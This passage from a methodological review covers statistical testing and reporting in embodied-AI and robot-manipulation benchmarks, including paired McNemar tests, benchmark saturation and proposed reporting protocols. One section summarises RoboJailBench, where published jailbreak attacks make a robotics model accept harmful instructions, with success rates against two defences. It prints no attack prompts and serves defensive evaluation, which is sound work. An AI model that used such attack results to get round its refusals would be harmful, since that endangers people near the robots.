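Some episodes are harder than others. If two policies attempt different episodes, one may get an easier set. Running both on the same episodes removes this source of error and lets researchers look at where their results differ. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), which tests parts of a robot system, calculates the change in success from policy A to policy B as

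Δ = (*n*₀₁ − *n*₁₀) / *N*,

where *n*₀₁ is the number of episodes in which only B succeeds, *n*₁₀ the number in which only A succeeds, and *N* the number of pairs. The exact McNemar test then ignores the episodes in which both policies did equally well. It gives the chance (*p*) that fair coin tosses would divide the remaining episodes at least as unevenly.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes and agent B in 80. If they were tested on separate episodes, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the results don't establish which agent is better. If they were tested on the same episodes, the uncertainty also depends on how often one agent succeeded where the other failed.

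| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Same result | McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results mostly agree | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.013 |
| Results often differ | 15 | 25 | 60 | 0.15 |

The totals are the same in both rows, but only the top row is good evidence that B is better. Readers can't see this difference if a paper publishes only the two success rates. They need the result of each episode, or at least the counts in the table.

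Pairing helps less when chance changes many outcomes. Abbas and Seraj found that about a third of paired outcomes changed when they reran a policy with the same weights. They calculated that if 30% of pairs differ, researchers can reliably detect a change of about 27 points with 32 pairs, 19 points with 64, 14 with 128 and 10 with 256.

In the butter task, six episodes changed outcome between the two runs, all from success to failure. A McNemar test gives *p* = 0.03, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, although the policy had not changed. (This was one of four such reruns, so one small *p* isn't very surprising.) If the second run had included an attack that had no effect, the attack success rate (ASR) among clean successes would still have been 6/14, or 43%.

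Large effects are still detectable. Abbas and Seraj edited the policy's weights to stop it misreading an instruction about a cube and a banana. On 128 new pairs, the edit raised successes from 27 to 106, turning 81 failures into successes and only two successes into failures.

Comparing many systems also makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests whether policies adapt to changes in the scene, ran 14 policies on the same 8,000 pairs of normal and changed episodes. That allows 91 comparisons between policies, and about four or five would look significant at the 5% level even if all the policies were equally good. *LIBERO-MAX* uses paired intervals and applies the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance when there are many comparisons.

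### Why more trials may add little information

The intervals above assume that trials are independent, but in robot tests they often aren't. *Physical AI* notes that trials can share a setup, an operator or one continuous period of operation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind, so a part dropped in the first job may cause the robot to fail the next three. The paper recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis, or modelling the links between its jobs.

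A standard formula shows how much information related trials contain. If *n* trials fall into groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have correlation *ρ*, then

effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose a team wants to know how well a robot handles unfamiliar objects and tests it on five objects, 20 times each. If trials on the same object have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 trials provide about as much information as 9.5 independent ones. More attempts with the same five objects would barely help. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also says that the number of objects, rather than the number of attempts, is what matters for claims about unseen objects.

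Benchmark variants can have this problem too, because variants of one task share its difficulty. LIBERO-Plus derives its variants from a much smaller set of LIBERO tasks. On the LIBERO-Object variants, π0.5 scored higher than SmolVLA-LP when the instructions contained irrelevant text, but removing the text appeared to reverse their order. This reversal was statistically clear when Ide and colleagues treated the variants as the sample, but not when they also accounted for the choice of underlying tasks. The reversal between π0 and SmolVLA-LP was statistically clear in both analyses.

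Repeating a test with new random seeds measures how much its scores vary between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, ran one model three times on the same questions, and the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.5 points. Low variation between seeds shows that a score is repeatable, but the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty, and a different set might change the ranking.

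A paper that claims one training method is better than another also needs several trained models. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a study of robot control, trains ten policies for each condition and tests each policy in 128 environments. It counts ten observations per condition, because testing a policy in 128 environments only makes the measurement of that one policy more precise.

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) shows how the choice of training seed can reverse a ranking. It trained two models, EffVLA and OFT, from scratch with five seeds each. On LIBERO-Plus, EffVLA averaged 79.0% and OFT 77.9%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points across seeds. EffVLA led under all five seeds, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, so its small advantage is probably real. But if one team had published only EffVLA's second run (77.2%) and another only OFT's first (79.0%), OFT would have appeared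 better.

### What VLA papers report

Most papers don't give readers enough information to make these checks. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey posted in June, recorded which metrics appear in 582 papers released between January 2023 and May 2026.

| Year | Papers | Task success | Safety | Uncertainty | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 56.3% |
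| 2024 | 87 | 97.7% | 4.6% | 24.1% | 52.9% |
| 2025 | 319 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 62.1% |
| 2026, to May | 128 | 98.4% | 5.5% | 19.5% | 51.6% |
| All | 582 | 98.3% | 4.0% | 16.7% | 57.9% |

"Success only" means a paper reports success on normal tests, shifted tests or both, but not latency (how long the model takes to respond), safety or uncertainty. The survey's main text describes these papers as using success rate as their sole metric, which is too strong because they could also report other metrics, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

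The 16.7% figure for uncertainty is generous because it counts confidence intervals, standard errors, significance tests and standard deviations across seeds or trials, and a standard deviation across three seeds can leave out most of the uncertainty. The share was lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, although the 2023 figure comes from only 48 papers. Leaving out uncertainty matters most on LIBERO, where several recent models average above 98%, within about two points of each other. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of statistical significance as one of four ways a benchmark can fail to support claims of progress. Of the five benchmarks it audited, LIBERO and CALVIN failed more than one check.

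Safety metrics appear in 4.0% of the papers, or about 23. The survey includes collisions, unsafe contacts, broken constraints and human interventions in this category. For most of these systems, a reader can't tell whether a robot that completed its task also knocked over other objects.

The survey covers only robot manipulation and excludes papers solely about navigation, walking or driving, so its percentages can't be applied to VLN or to most of the navigation attacks discussed earlier. It drew its papers from public reading lists, Hugging Face's daily selection and Google Scholar. These sources probably favour papers that attracted attention. It also removed papers with too little detail to identify the test, and including them might have made reporting look even worse.

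### Simulators, hosted models and judges that change

A result can also become hard to reproduce when something outside the paper changes. Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, is a well-documented case. Its second version has rewritten reward functions, which give a learning program feedback on its performance, and uses three times as many numbers to describe the state of the scene. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that its scores were lower than those in an earlier study because the earlier study had used version 1.

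*Meta-World+* (2025) later found that mixing results from the two versions had misled researchers about which algorithms were better. Copying scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods had probably made this worse. *Meta-World+* lets users choose between the two sets of rewards, so they can still reproduce old results. Replacing both with a third set would have created another group of scores that nobody could compare with the rest.

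Hosted models are harder to preserve because the company running them can update or withdraw them, and outsiders can't keep a copy. A navigation agent that relies on a hosted model may therefore score differently even if its own code hasn't changed. Recording the exact model version and test date at least shows readers that two papers may have used different models. Saving the model's replies lets others check the scoring, but they can't use those replies to test the agent in new episodes, which would require new ones.

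Model judges can change in the same way. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026), a study of image recognition, records the judge's version, instructions and settings, and saves each verdict for reuse. It also repeats the judging with other models, different wording and a different input order. Embodied question answering could use the same precautions. Saved verdicts guarantee that a rerun gives the same score, but they also preserve the judge's mistakes, so repeated judging is needed to measure how much the score depends on the judge.

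## The case for unified evaluation and the objections to it

Many of the researchers who describe these problems recommend the same remedy, a common way of testing. The argument for it has four premises:

1. To claim progress is to claim that one system is better than another, which takes a comparison.
2. A comparison is fair only if both systems face the same conditions.
3. Separate teams won't produce the same conditions unless they follow a common protocol.
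4. The gain from a common protocol is greater than its cost.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits most papers, since they claim that a new method is better than older ones. But some results are useful without a comparison between methods. A warehouse owner may only need to know whether a robot can do one job, and human performance can serve as the reference for a whole field. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, tested 30 policies on 42 simulated manipulation tasks. The best policy averaged 8.8% success, while experts who steered the robot by remote control averaged 76.0%. That gap would matter even if they had tested only one policy. The premise therefore applies to claims of improvement. For those, *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* recommends treating a laboratory's own robot tests as demonstrations, because such tests rarely show that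 one model is better than another.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. For example, X-VLA lost its 13-point lead once both models carried out ten actions at a time. *RoboArena* seems to count against the premise. Its evaluators, at seven universities, chose their own tasks and scenes for 612 blind pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 episodes, and ranked all seven by average progress. The pairwise ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy.

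The comparison somewhat favored the pairwise ranking. The reference ranking covers the same tasks, and 1,224 of its 4,284 episodes are the paired episodes, whereas the fixed test was used to predict results on tasks it didn't include. Still, 17 tasks are a narrow basis for ranking policies that are supposed to handle almost anything. The second premise also still holds, because both policies in each pair were tested in the same scene. Conditions can vary between comparisons as long as they match within each one. The paper acknowledges that such a free design makes it hard to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle.

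One objection to the third premise is that researchers have already converged without a central protocol. LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN account for over 70% of the VLA papers with simulated tests in *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*. However, papers use these names for different tests, and the field hasn't converged on the most informative ones. Benchmarks with richer scenes, longer tasks or systematic perturbations appear in fewer than 30% of the papers. Researchers also have a reason to avoid a common test on which their model does badly. The blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* remarks on how easy it is to pick benchmarks that suit one's own model. The post gives no data for this, but it fits the finding by Choi and colleagues that 81% of models had results on only one benchmark.

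The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Running a shared test takes fairly little effort once it exists. RoboDojo's 180 real-robot trials take about 3.4 hours per policy, excluding training. Building and staffing a test takes far more effort. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of over 100 robots with up to 30 full-time operators. The gain is hard to quantify because it consists mostly of avoided mistakes, such as the wrong conclusions about algorithms that came from mixing two versions of Meta-World. It also depends on how well the shared test works, and two recent benchmarks offer some evidence on that.

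### What shared conditions achieve in NavTrust

NavTrust (Jiang et al., March 2026) tested seven navigation agents, three that follow route instructions and four that find objects. It altered the camera images in eight ways, such as blur, lens flare and lost frames, and the depth readings in four, such as random noise and missing data. For the agents that follow instructions, it also altered the instructions, for example by masking words, changing the style or adding misleading text. Every altered episode has an unaltered counterpart.

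The paper's retention scores for altered images range from 0.62 for NaVid, an instruction follower, to 0.94 for VLFM, an object finder. VLFM did much worse with altered depth readings. Random noise cut its success rate from 50% to 0%, and false echoes cut it to 27%, so its average depth retention can't have been above 0.63. With altered instructions, retention was 0.64 for NaVid and 0.48 for ETPNav, another instruction follower.

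NavTrust provides comparisons within one task that separate papers couldn't. Jiang and colleagues tested three object finders that use depth on the same dataset at the same severity. With random depth noise, WMNav's success rate fell only from 55% to 49%, while L3MVN's fell from 50% to 2% and VLFM's fell to zero. Having a depth sensor alone therefore doesn't explain an agent's fragility. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav's success rate drops less because it makes most of its decisions from camera images.

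The seven agents shouldn't be ranked together, though. VLFM's 0.94 and NaVid's 0.62 come from different tasks and datasets, and blurred images may do more harm to an agent that has to recognise a series of landmarks. The agents also face different perturbations. Those without a depth sensor skip the depth tests, object finders have no route instructions to alter, and one kind of malicious prompt applies to only two of the three instruction followers.

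The results also differ in severity. ETPNav's depth retention was 0.87 on RxR, at severity 0.5, but apparently only 0.62 on R2R, at severity 0.6. Because both the severity and the dataset changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. NavTrust offers more than the field had before, but it is less unified than the word suggests, since it supports separate rankings for each task, dataset, severity and kind of perturbation.

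Unified evaluation also allows a fair comparison of defences. On R2R, Jiang and colleagues gave ETPNav adapters, small extra layers trained to correct faulty input. Retention was then 0.89 for depth but 0.33 for images. Training ETPNav to imitate a more robust model gave 0.85 for depth and 0.93 for images. The adapters would have looked like the better defence if only depth had been tested.

### RoboJailBench and the choice of dataset

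RoboJailBench covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model accept a harmful instruction. Yeke and colleagues derived 18 kinds of harm, including collisions, excessive force and unauthorised recording, from robot safety standards, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and accident reports. The benchmark has 590 images, each paired with a harmful and a harmless instruction. Of these images, 90 were made to cover the harms evenly, and the rest come from five existing datasets, 100 from each.

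Without any attack, five models refused 88% to 98% of the harmful instructions and accepted 95% to 99% of the harmless ones. Yeke and colleagues then ran four published attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which had the lowest refusal rate of the five. They tested it alone and with two defences, a protective prompt from Google and a separate checking system called RoboGuard. The table's second column gives the success rate of the most effective attack on the undefended model. The other columns give the share of harmful instructions refused, averaged over the four attacks.

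| Images | Most effective attack | Refused, no defence | Refused, Google's prompt | Refused, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 37% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| RoboVQA | 96% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| RH20T | 99% | 39.8% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Robo2VLM | 29% | 81.0% | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Driving scenes | 98% | 57.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Made for RoboJailBench | 94% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 65.0% |

The same attack was the most effective on all six datasets, but its success rate against the same model ranged from 29% to 99%. Two papers that each used one of these datasets could have reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous the attack is. They could also have ranked the two defences differently, since each defence leads on three datasets (although RoboGuard's lead on RoboVQA is less than one percentage point). Overall, the defences are within the margin of error of each other, and both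 raise the average refusal rate only slightly, from 59% to about 65%.

The averages hide a large difference in what the defences do. The most effective attack had the same success rate with and without RoboGuard on every dataset. On the images made for RoboJailBench, RoboGuard reduced another attack's success rate from 81% to 31%. Whether RoboGuard beats Google's prompt therefore depends on the attacks in the test as well as the images.

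A common test can also suit one method better than another. RoboGuard needs a set of safety rules and a map of the scene, which the other defence doesn't, so Yeke and colleagues had to supply them as best they could. RoboGuard also sometimes dropped words such as "violently" when it translated an instruction into robot commands. It might do better on a robot designed to work with it.

### What real-robot platforms hold fixed

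Researchers can download a dataset, but they cannot copy another laboratory's physical test environment as easily. Shared tests on physical robots therefore have to fix some conditions and let others vary, and the main platforms differ in which ones they fix.

| Platform | The same for every policy | Trials | Evidence that results repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Robot model; scene within each pair; blind judging | 612 comparisons, seven institutions | About 100 comparisons give a good ranking |
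| RoboColosseum, open track | Robot setup; scene within each pair; blind judging | 5,699 comparisons, 124 sites | 400 to 500 well-chosen comparisons agree about 90% with the full ranking |
| VLA-REPLICA | Robot, lighting, cameras, objects, starting positions | 270 per policy, nine policies | Averages for four policies within 3 points at a second site |
| RoboDojo, real tasks | Robots, lighting, cameras, starting layouts | 180 per policy, ten policies | Overall success had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points over three rounds |

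RoboChallenge hosts its own robots, and developers submit their models for a set of 30 tasks. ManipulationNet instead sends laboratories standard kits of objects. Huang and colleagues, who built VLA-REPLICA, object that hosted services make developers wait for results and that ManipulationNet requires expensive equipment and a lot of work to reproduce.

VLA-REPLICA offers the most direct evidence that two sites can get the same score. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or requirements, four policies averaged 8%, 27%, 30% and 39% at the first site and 10%, 25%, 33% and 38% at the second. However, the second site ran only 40 of these trials per policy, so a score of 38% there has a margin of error of about 15 points. With so few trials, even identical sites would usually produce scores further apart than these. Luck probably contributed to the close match, and a moderate difference between the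 sites could have gone undetected.

RoboDojo's variation of 1.3 points also looks less impressive given how low its scores are. The three best policies succeeded in 12.8%, 7.2% and 4.4% of real trials, so the order of the second and third is fairly uncertain.

RoboDojo combines simulated and real tests but doesn't pair them task by task. Ten policies were evaluated on both, and the rank correlation between their average scores is only about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't prove that the simulator is unrealistic, but neither ranking can replace the other.

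In RoboArena, developers run their own models and connect them to the robots over the internet. This should prevent many of the settings errors that Choi and colleagues found, because the people who know the model best are running it. Companies can also take part without releasing their models. The network delay was negligible for RoboArena's tasks but could be a problem for faster ones.

A shared platform can support comparisons that separate papers could hardly make. Specialised VLA models and general-purpose AI models are normally evaluated on different tests, but in the open track of RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues compared them on the same robots. The general-purpose model made more progress in 394 of 901 paired trials and the VLA model in 265, with 242 ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more progress than their VLA opponents, while Grok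 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less. None of the systems was reliable, and the highest success rate in any task category was 13%.

### Standardised but uninformative

A benchmark can have identical conditions for everyone and still reveal very little. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a score supports a claim of progress only if four conditions hold:

- The benchmark separates the leading models.
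- The metric captures the ability that the paper claims.
- The procedure allows comparison between papers.
- There are good grounds for inferring real-world performance from the test.

Standardisation mainly helps with the third condition. LIBERO meets that condition fairly well, because its tasks are public and hundreds of researchers know them. But it fails the first because it is saturated, with several models now above 98% and at most two points left to gain. Strong recent models score about 40% to 55% on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with more complex scenes, so it can still distinguish between them.

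Scores can also bunch at the bottom. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, 17 of the 30 policies averaged below 2%, so their order means little. OpenVLA-OFT came last with a success rate of 0.02%, although its published LIBERO score is 97.1%. The model was trained on different data for each benchmark, so the two figures don't measure the same trained system, but they do show that a high LIBERO score guarantees little about performance on harder tasks.

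A benchmark can stop meeting the fourth condition as models change. SimplerEnv's simulated scores correlated strongly with real performance on the two robot setups it was built for. But it doesn't support models that use a camera on the robot's wrist, and later work found that it failed to predict how newer general-purpose models perform. If SimplerEnv had been the field's only standard, researchers would have been comparing those newer models using precise scores that didn't reflect their real performance.

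Saturation and overfitting are good reasons to replace a benchmark from time to time, and organisers can do this without giving up shared conditions. Chen and colleagues publish the layouts used for RoboDojo's main ranking so that anyone can repeat the test, and they also check each submission on hidden layouts to catch overfitting. RoboArena's evaluators invent new tasks as they go. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind because they need few expensive trials and are harder to overfit. The protection is only partial, since the paper also notes that the developers of the language model Llama 4 appear to have tuned it for the chatbot tournament that inspired the robot tournaments.

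### Whether similar benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measured the same ability well, they would rank systems in roughly the same order, and the choice between them would matter less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested this for AI agents that use software tools, such as email. They ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average.

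The four benchmarks cover three different risks: harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and breaking rules to reach a goal. A model may handle one well and another badly, so the result is a good reason not to treat any of the four as a measure of general safety. It doesn't show that any of them measures its own risk badly.

In RoboColosseum's second track, Nguyen and colleagues trained five VLA models on the same 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on four robots. Agreement between the four robots' rankings of the models was 0.24, about what unrelated rankings would produce. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101, a cheap single arm, with 82.4% success, but third on the more expensive Franka arm, with 42.4%. Each robot had its own five tasks, so the differences may come from the tasks as much as from the robots. Rankings also differed between the two tracks. MolmoAct2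 had the highest estimated score of the VLA models in all six categories of the open track, where nobody trained on the test tasks. In the second track, where both models were trained on the demonstrations, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 on all three robots the tracks share.

VLA-REPLICA and RoboColosseum's second track are closer in purpose. In both, researchers train models on demonstrations for the SO-101 arm and test them on the same kinds of task. Three models appear in both.

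| Model | VLA-REPLICA, familiar tasks | RoboColosseum, SO-101 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53% | 77.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42% | 82.4% |
| MolmoAct2 | 39% | 59.2% |

The scores differ by up to 40 points, so numbers from the two columns are not comparable. The rankings are more alike. MolmoAct2 is third in both, and although the top two swap places, GR00T's lead in RoboColosseum is small enough to be due to chance. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the agreement is better than among the four safety benchmarks or the four robots, as one would expect if a test's purpose matters more than its label.

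### Kinds of task, changing attacks and cost

Navigation, question answering and manipulation have no common unit of success, and robots also differ physically. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that joints, sensors and motors often matter more than the program. A proper comparison of rival humanoid robots would then look like a human contest, such as a race to load a dishwasher. These differences are a convincing objection to a single benchmark for all of embodied AI, but the four premises don't require one because they concern systems that attempt the same task.

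Security raises a different difficulty because a fixed list of attacks can't represent real attackers, who adapt. Jiang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on navigation to future work, and Yeke and colleagues run each attack with its published default settings. A defence could do well on both benchmarks by blocking only familiar attacks. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the attacker's access, budget and aim rather than the attacks, and letting each team search for the best attack within those limits. Every defence would still be tested against the listed attacks as a minimum.

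Adding new attacks to the list also helps, but it makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. On the RH20T images, the undefended model refused 39.75% of harmful instructions on average over four attacks. If the organisers added a fifth attack that never worked, the average would rise to 51.8% without the model becoming any safer.

Some critics worry that a single score will hide trade-offs. VLFM's performance collapses under depth noise, for example, and an overall average would hide this. But a shared benchmark doesn't have to average its results and can report several scores. On a humanoid robot in RoboColosseum, no policy completed any of the five tasks, so success rates alone would have made the policies look identical, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

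The remaining objection is that standards favour well-funded laboratories. To appear on RoboDojo's verified leaderboard, a team has to report simulated results over three random seeds, test on three kinds of robot and release its trained model and code. These requirements are sensible, but training several versions of a large model is expensive, and many companies won't release theirs. Other platforms have tried to make evaluation more accessible. VLA-REPLICA's $1,050 test bench takes under an hour to assemble. RoboArena gives evaluators one comparison of their own policy for every comparison they run for others, and several institutions donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 free hours of testing to academic laboratories and partners.

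Test designers can influence results, as funders can, because they choose the conditions. Several of the researchers behind RoboColosseum helped develop MolmoAct2, and two of the three training datasets listed for RoboColosseum's open track come from the MolmoAct2 project. MolmoAct2 did best among the VLA models in that track. Blind judging protects against biased verdicts but not against a choice of training data that happens to suit one model. There is no sign that anyone chose the data to favour MolmoAct2, and the same researchers published the second track, in which it lost to π0.5. RoboDojo's organisers try to limit such influence by having a non-profit foundation run the leaderboard with academic partners and no commercial funding.

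### Degrees of unification

"Unified evaluation" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much they ask researchers to give up.

| What is unified | What everyone shares | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Software interface | The way a model connects to a test | Tasks, data, metrics and many settings |
| Reporting format | The list of facts that each paper states | Everything on that list |
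| Metric | The formula and success rule | Tasks, data and difficulty |
| Benchmark | Tasks, data, rules and usually metrics | The system, and any settings the rules leave open |

A common interface saves work and removes one source of error. RoboDojo's software, XPolicyLab, connects 30 policies to both its simulated and real tests. But a common interface doesn't make two results comparable if the tasks differ, and a mistake in it can damage every model's score.

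A common reporting format lets readers see which results are comparable, though it doesn't make them comparable either. If Jiang and colleagues hadn't stated the severity for each dataset, readers might have attributed the difference between ETPNav's two depth scores to the datasets alone. Few of the objections to unified evaluation apply to a reporting format. The format can't saturate, doesn't force different tasks onto one scale, and takes little beyond the time to write things down.

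A common metric makes much more sense within a task than across tasks. The retention scores in NavTrust, for example, don't belong in one ranking, even though retention is a ratio that can be computed for any task.

A common benchmark allows the fairest comparisons but also attracts the most serious objections, including saturation, overfitting and the influence of its designers. The evidence favours a few benchmarks for each task over a single one. Researchers who used only one of RoboJailBench's six datasets would have chosen different defences depending on which one they used. π0.5's strong results on VLA-REPLICA, RoboDojo's real robots and two of RoboColosseum's arms make it a more credible leader than a record score on any one of them would. This approach requires researchers to test the same systems on several benchmarks, which is still rare for VLA models.

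## What a shared protocol would need to specify

An evaluation protocol is the full set of rules for running and scoring a test. A shared protocol could be a reporting format, with papers filling in the same fields for whichever benchmark they use. Eleven fields would cover the problems described so far.

| Field | What to state | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and success rule | Goal, stopping condition, threshold and how to measure it | A robot 2 m from the goal passes at 3 m and fails at 1 m |
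| Data | Dataset version, split and list of episodes | Tests with the same name can contain different tasks |
| Robot and interface | Body, sensors, action space, actions between observations | Matching the last of these erased a 13-point lead on LIBERO |
| Prior exposure | Earlier training in the same building or on the same tasks | A program that copies demonstrations scores above 90% on LIBERO |
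| Perturbation | Type, severity, alone or combined | Strong blur can stop a robot that copes with mild blur |
| Threat model | Attacker's access, knowledge, budget and aim | Extra attempts raise the attack success rate (ASR) of any method |
| Baselines | Clean runs, random perturbation, no defence, simple defence, adapted attack | Without them, ordinary failures can count as successful attacks |
| Metrics | Formula and denominator | One run can have an ASR of 25% or 36% |
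| Trials | Episodes, seeds, trained models and intervals | A small lead may be chance |
| Versions | Model weights or dated hosted model; judge and its instructions | Hosted models and judges change |
| Code and logs | Scripts, settings and the outcome of each episode | One wrong setting cut a score from 97.8% to 42% |

Some of these fields need more detail than papers usually give. A success rule can depend on timing as well as distance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes one benchmark for robot hands that counts a pick as successful when the cube is 0.20 m above its starting height, and another that requires the final condition to hold for a set time. It also mentions DexTrack, a method whose developers report every success rate under two sets of thresholds. The choice of thresholds can change the score for the same runs by nearly 20 points.

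The rules also have to say when an episode ends and how many tries a system gets. In *ETA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out physical tasks with software tools, an episode ends with success, termination by the environment, an exhausted budget, a safety stop or an infrastructure failure. Only the environment's official verdict counts as success, whatever the agent itself reports. *ETA* also separates two scores that are easy to confuse. If there are *N* tasks and *k* random seeds, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 when task *i* succeeds with seed *j*, then

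fixed-matrix success = (1/*Nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ,

Pass@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ.

An agent that completes each of ten tasks once in five tries has a fixed-matrix success of 20% and a Pass@5 of 100%.

The protocol would also need to limit the effort of agents built on general-purpose models, since an agent allowed to think for ten minutes could beat one allowed ten seconds even if its model is no better. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes that every report include a "harness card", a checklist about the software around the model. On it, researchers would state the reasoning effort, the limits on model calls, steps and time, and the rules for retries.

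Results on physical robots can depend on the day of the test. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of how robots gather training data, cites a policy that fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8 after an unrelated change in the laboratory, even though the starting conditions were identical. The team therefore alternated between competing policies within one session, under anonymous labels and from a shared set of 50 starting states. They released videos and the outcome of each episode so readers can check the pairing.

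Releasing code helps only if it is the code that produced the result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that, of the 63 papers in its sample with readable code, eight described a different training objective from the one in their code. A protocol should require the exact revision of the code used for each reported result.

### A common core and four modules

Four requirements make sense for every embodied task: paired clean and perturbed runs, the outcome of each episode, a measure of uncertainty, and a count of harm events.

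A clean score alone isn't enough. *XPolicyLab* (2026), the paper on RoboDojo's connecting software, lists the ten policies with the best clean scores on RoboTwin, from a leaderboard snapshot taken in August 2026. FastWAM had the highest clean score, 77.8%, but the lowest score of the ten in randomised scenes, 1.9%. π0.5 came third with a clean score of 70.7% and had the highest score of the ten in randomised scenes, 46.0%.

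A shared protocol needs to count harm events separately from task success, because a robot can do damage and still complete its task. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* recorded contact with the mirror panel but let the episode continue, which kept contact separate from success. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for checking robot runs against written specifications, cites a similar effort, SafeVLA-Bench, which reports the gap between success and safety on LIBERO and RoboCasa.

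Readers also need to know which episodes involved harm. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and causes harm in 21, the number of harmless successes could be anywhere from 59 to 79. A log with one line per episode, recording both success and harm, gives the exact number.

The remaining rules depend on the task.

| Module | What it adds to the core |
|---|---|
| Navigation | "Done" signal; walking or straight-line distance; success rate with SPL; a route metric and its point spacing; whether a collision ends the episode |
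| Question answering | Recording or exploration; answer format; score without images; treatment of declined answers; a separate exploration score |
| Task planning | Accepted plans or final states; simulator or model judge; separate results for safe and hazardous tasks; refusals |
| Manipulation | Starting positions; rule for partial credit; control frequency; friction and other contact settings |

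Contact settings are easy to overlook. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator. When another team ran the same grasps in a different simulator with lower friction, they succeeded half as often. Simulated fingers can also sink into an object and hold it in a way no real hand could, so the module should include the depth of this overlap for robot hands.

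### The minimum reporting protocol for VLA models

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 582 papers, contains the most detailed checklist for manipulation. The checklist requires some items in every paper with the relevant kind of test, and others only if the paper makes a particular claim.

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| Simulation, required | Success by task family; episodes per task; seeds; 95% intervals or standard errors; response time and control frequency; episode duration; benchmark and script versions, with any changed settings |
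| Real robot, required | Robot, cameras, action space, objects, layout, reset procedure and success rule; trials per task; 95% intervals; completion and response times; rates of human intervention, collision, broken constraints, unsafe contact and failed resets; causes of failure |
| If the paper claims success at long tasks | Subtasks completed; average sequence length; progress score where available; where in the sequence failures occur |
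| If it claims robustness | Success under each perturbation; relative drop from the clean baseline; whether perturbations are combined |
| If it claims language understanding | Success with original, reworded, ambiguous and distracting instructions |

The real-robot requirements would change practice most, because they include several safety metrics, which few papers report. A companion guide describes the evidence needed for different claims. For example, a paper that claims its policy transfers between robots should test it on at least two robots with different bodies.

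For main claims about real robots, the survey recommends at least 50 trials per task, which would be a large improvement on current practice. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reviewed 113 methods papers, of which 89 tested a real robot, and 19 of those never state the number of trials. Where papers give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10.

Fifty trials are still too few to establish a 10-point difference on one task. A policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 trials has a 95% interval from about 37% to 63%. If the true success rates of two policies are 60% and 70%, a test with 50 independent trials each will detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. Pairing the trials doesn't solve this. A 10-point lead over 50 pairs is a net gain of five episodes. Even if the results differ in only five episodes and the leading policy succeeds in all of them, the exact McNemar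 test gives *p* = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 pairs of trials, and a 10-point difference about 234, assuming that the policies get different results in 30% of pairs. The paper's proposed protocol, which nobody has yet run, would need 942 real trials to compare two policies on three tasks, including tests with unfamiliar objects. At a minute per trial, that is about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring.

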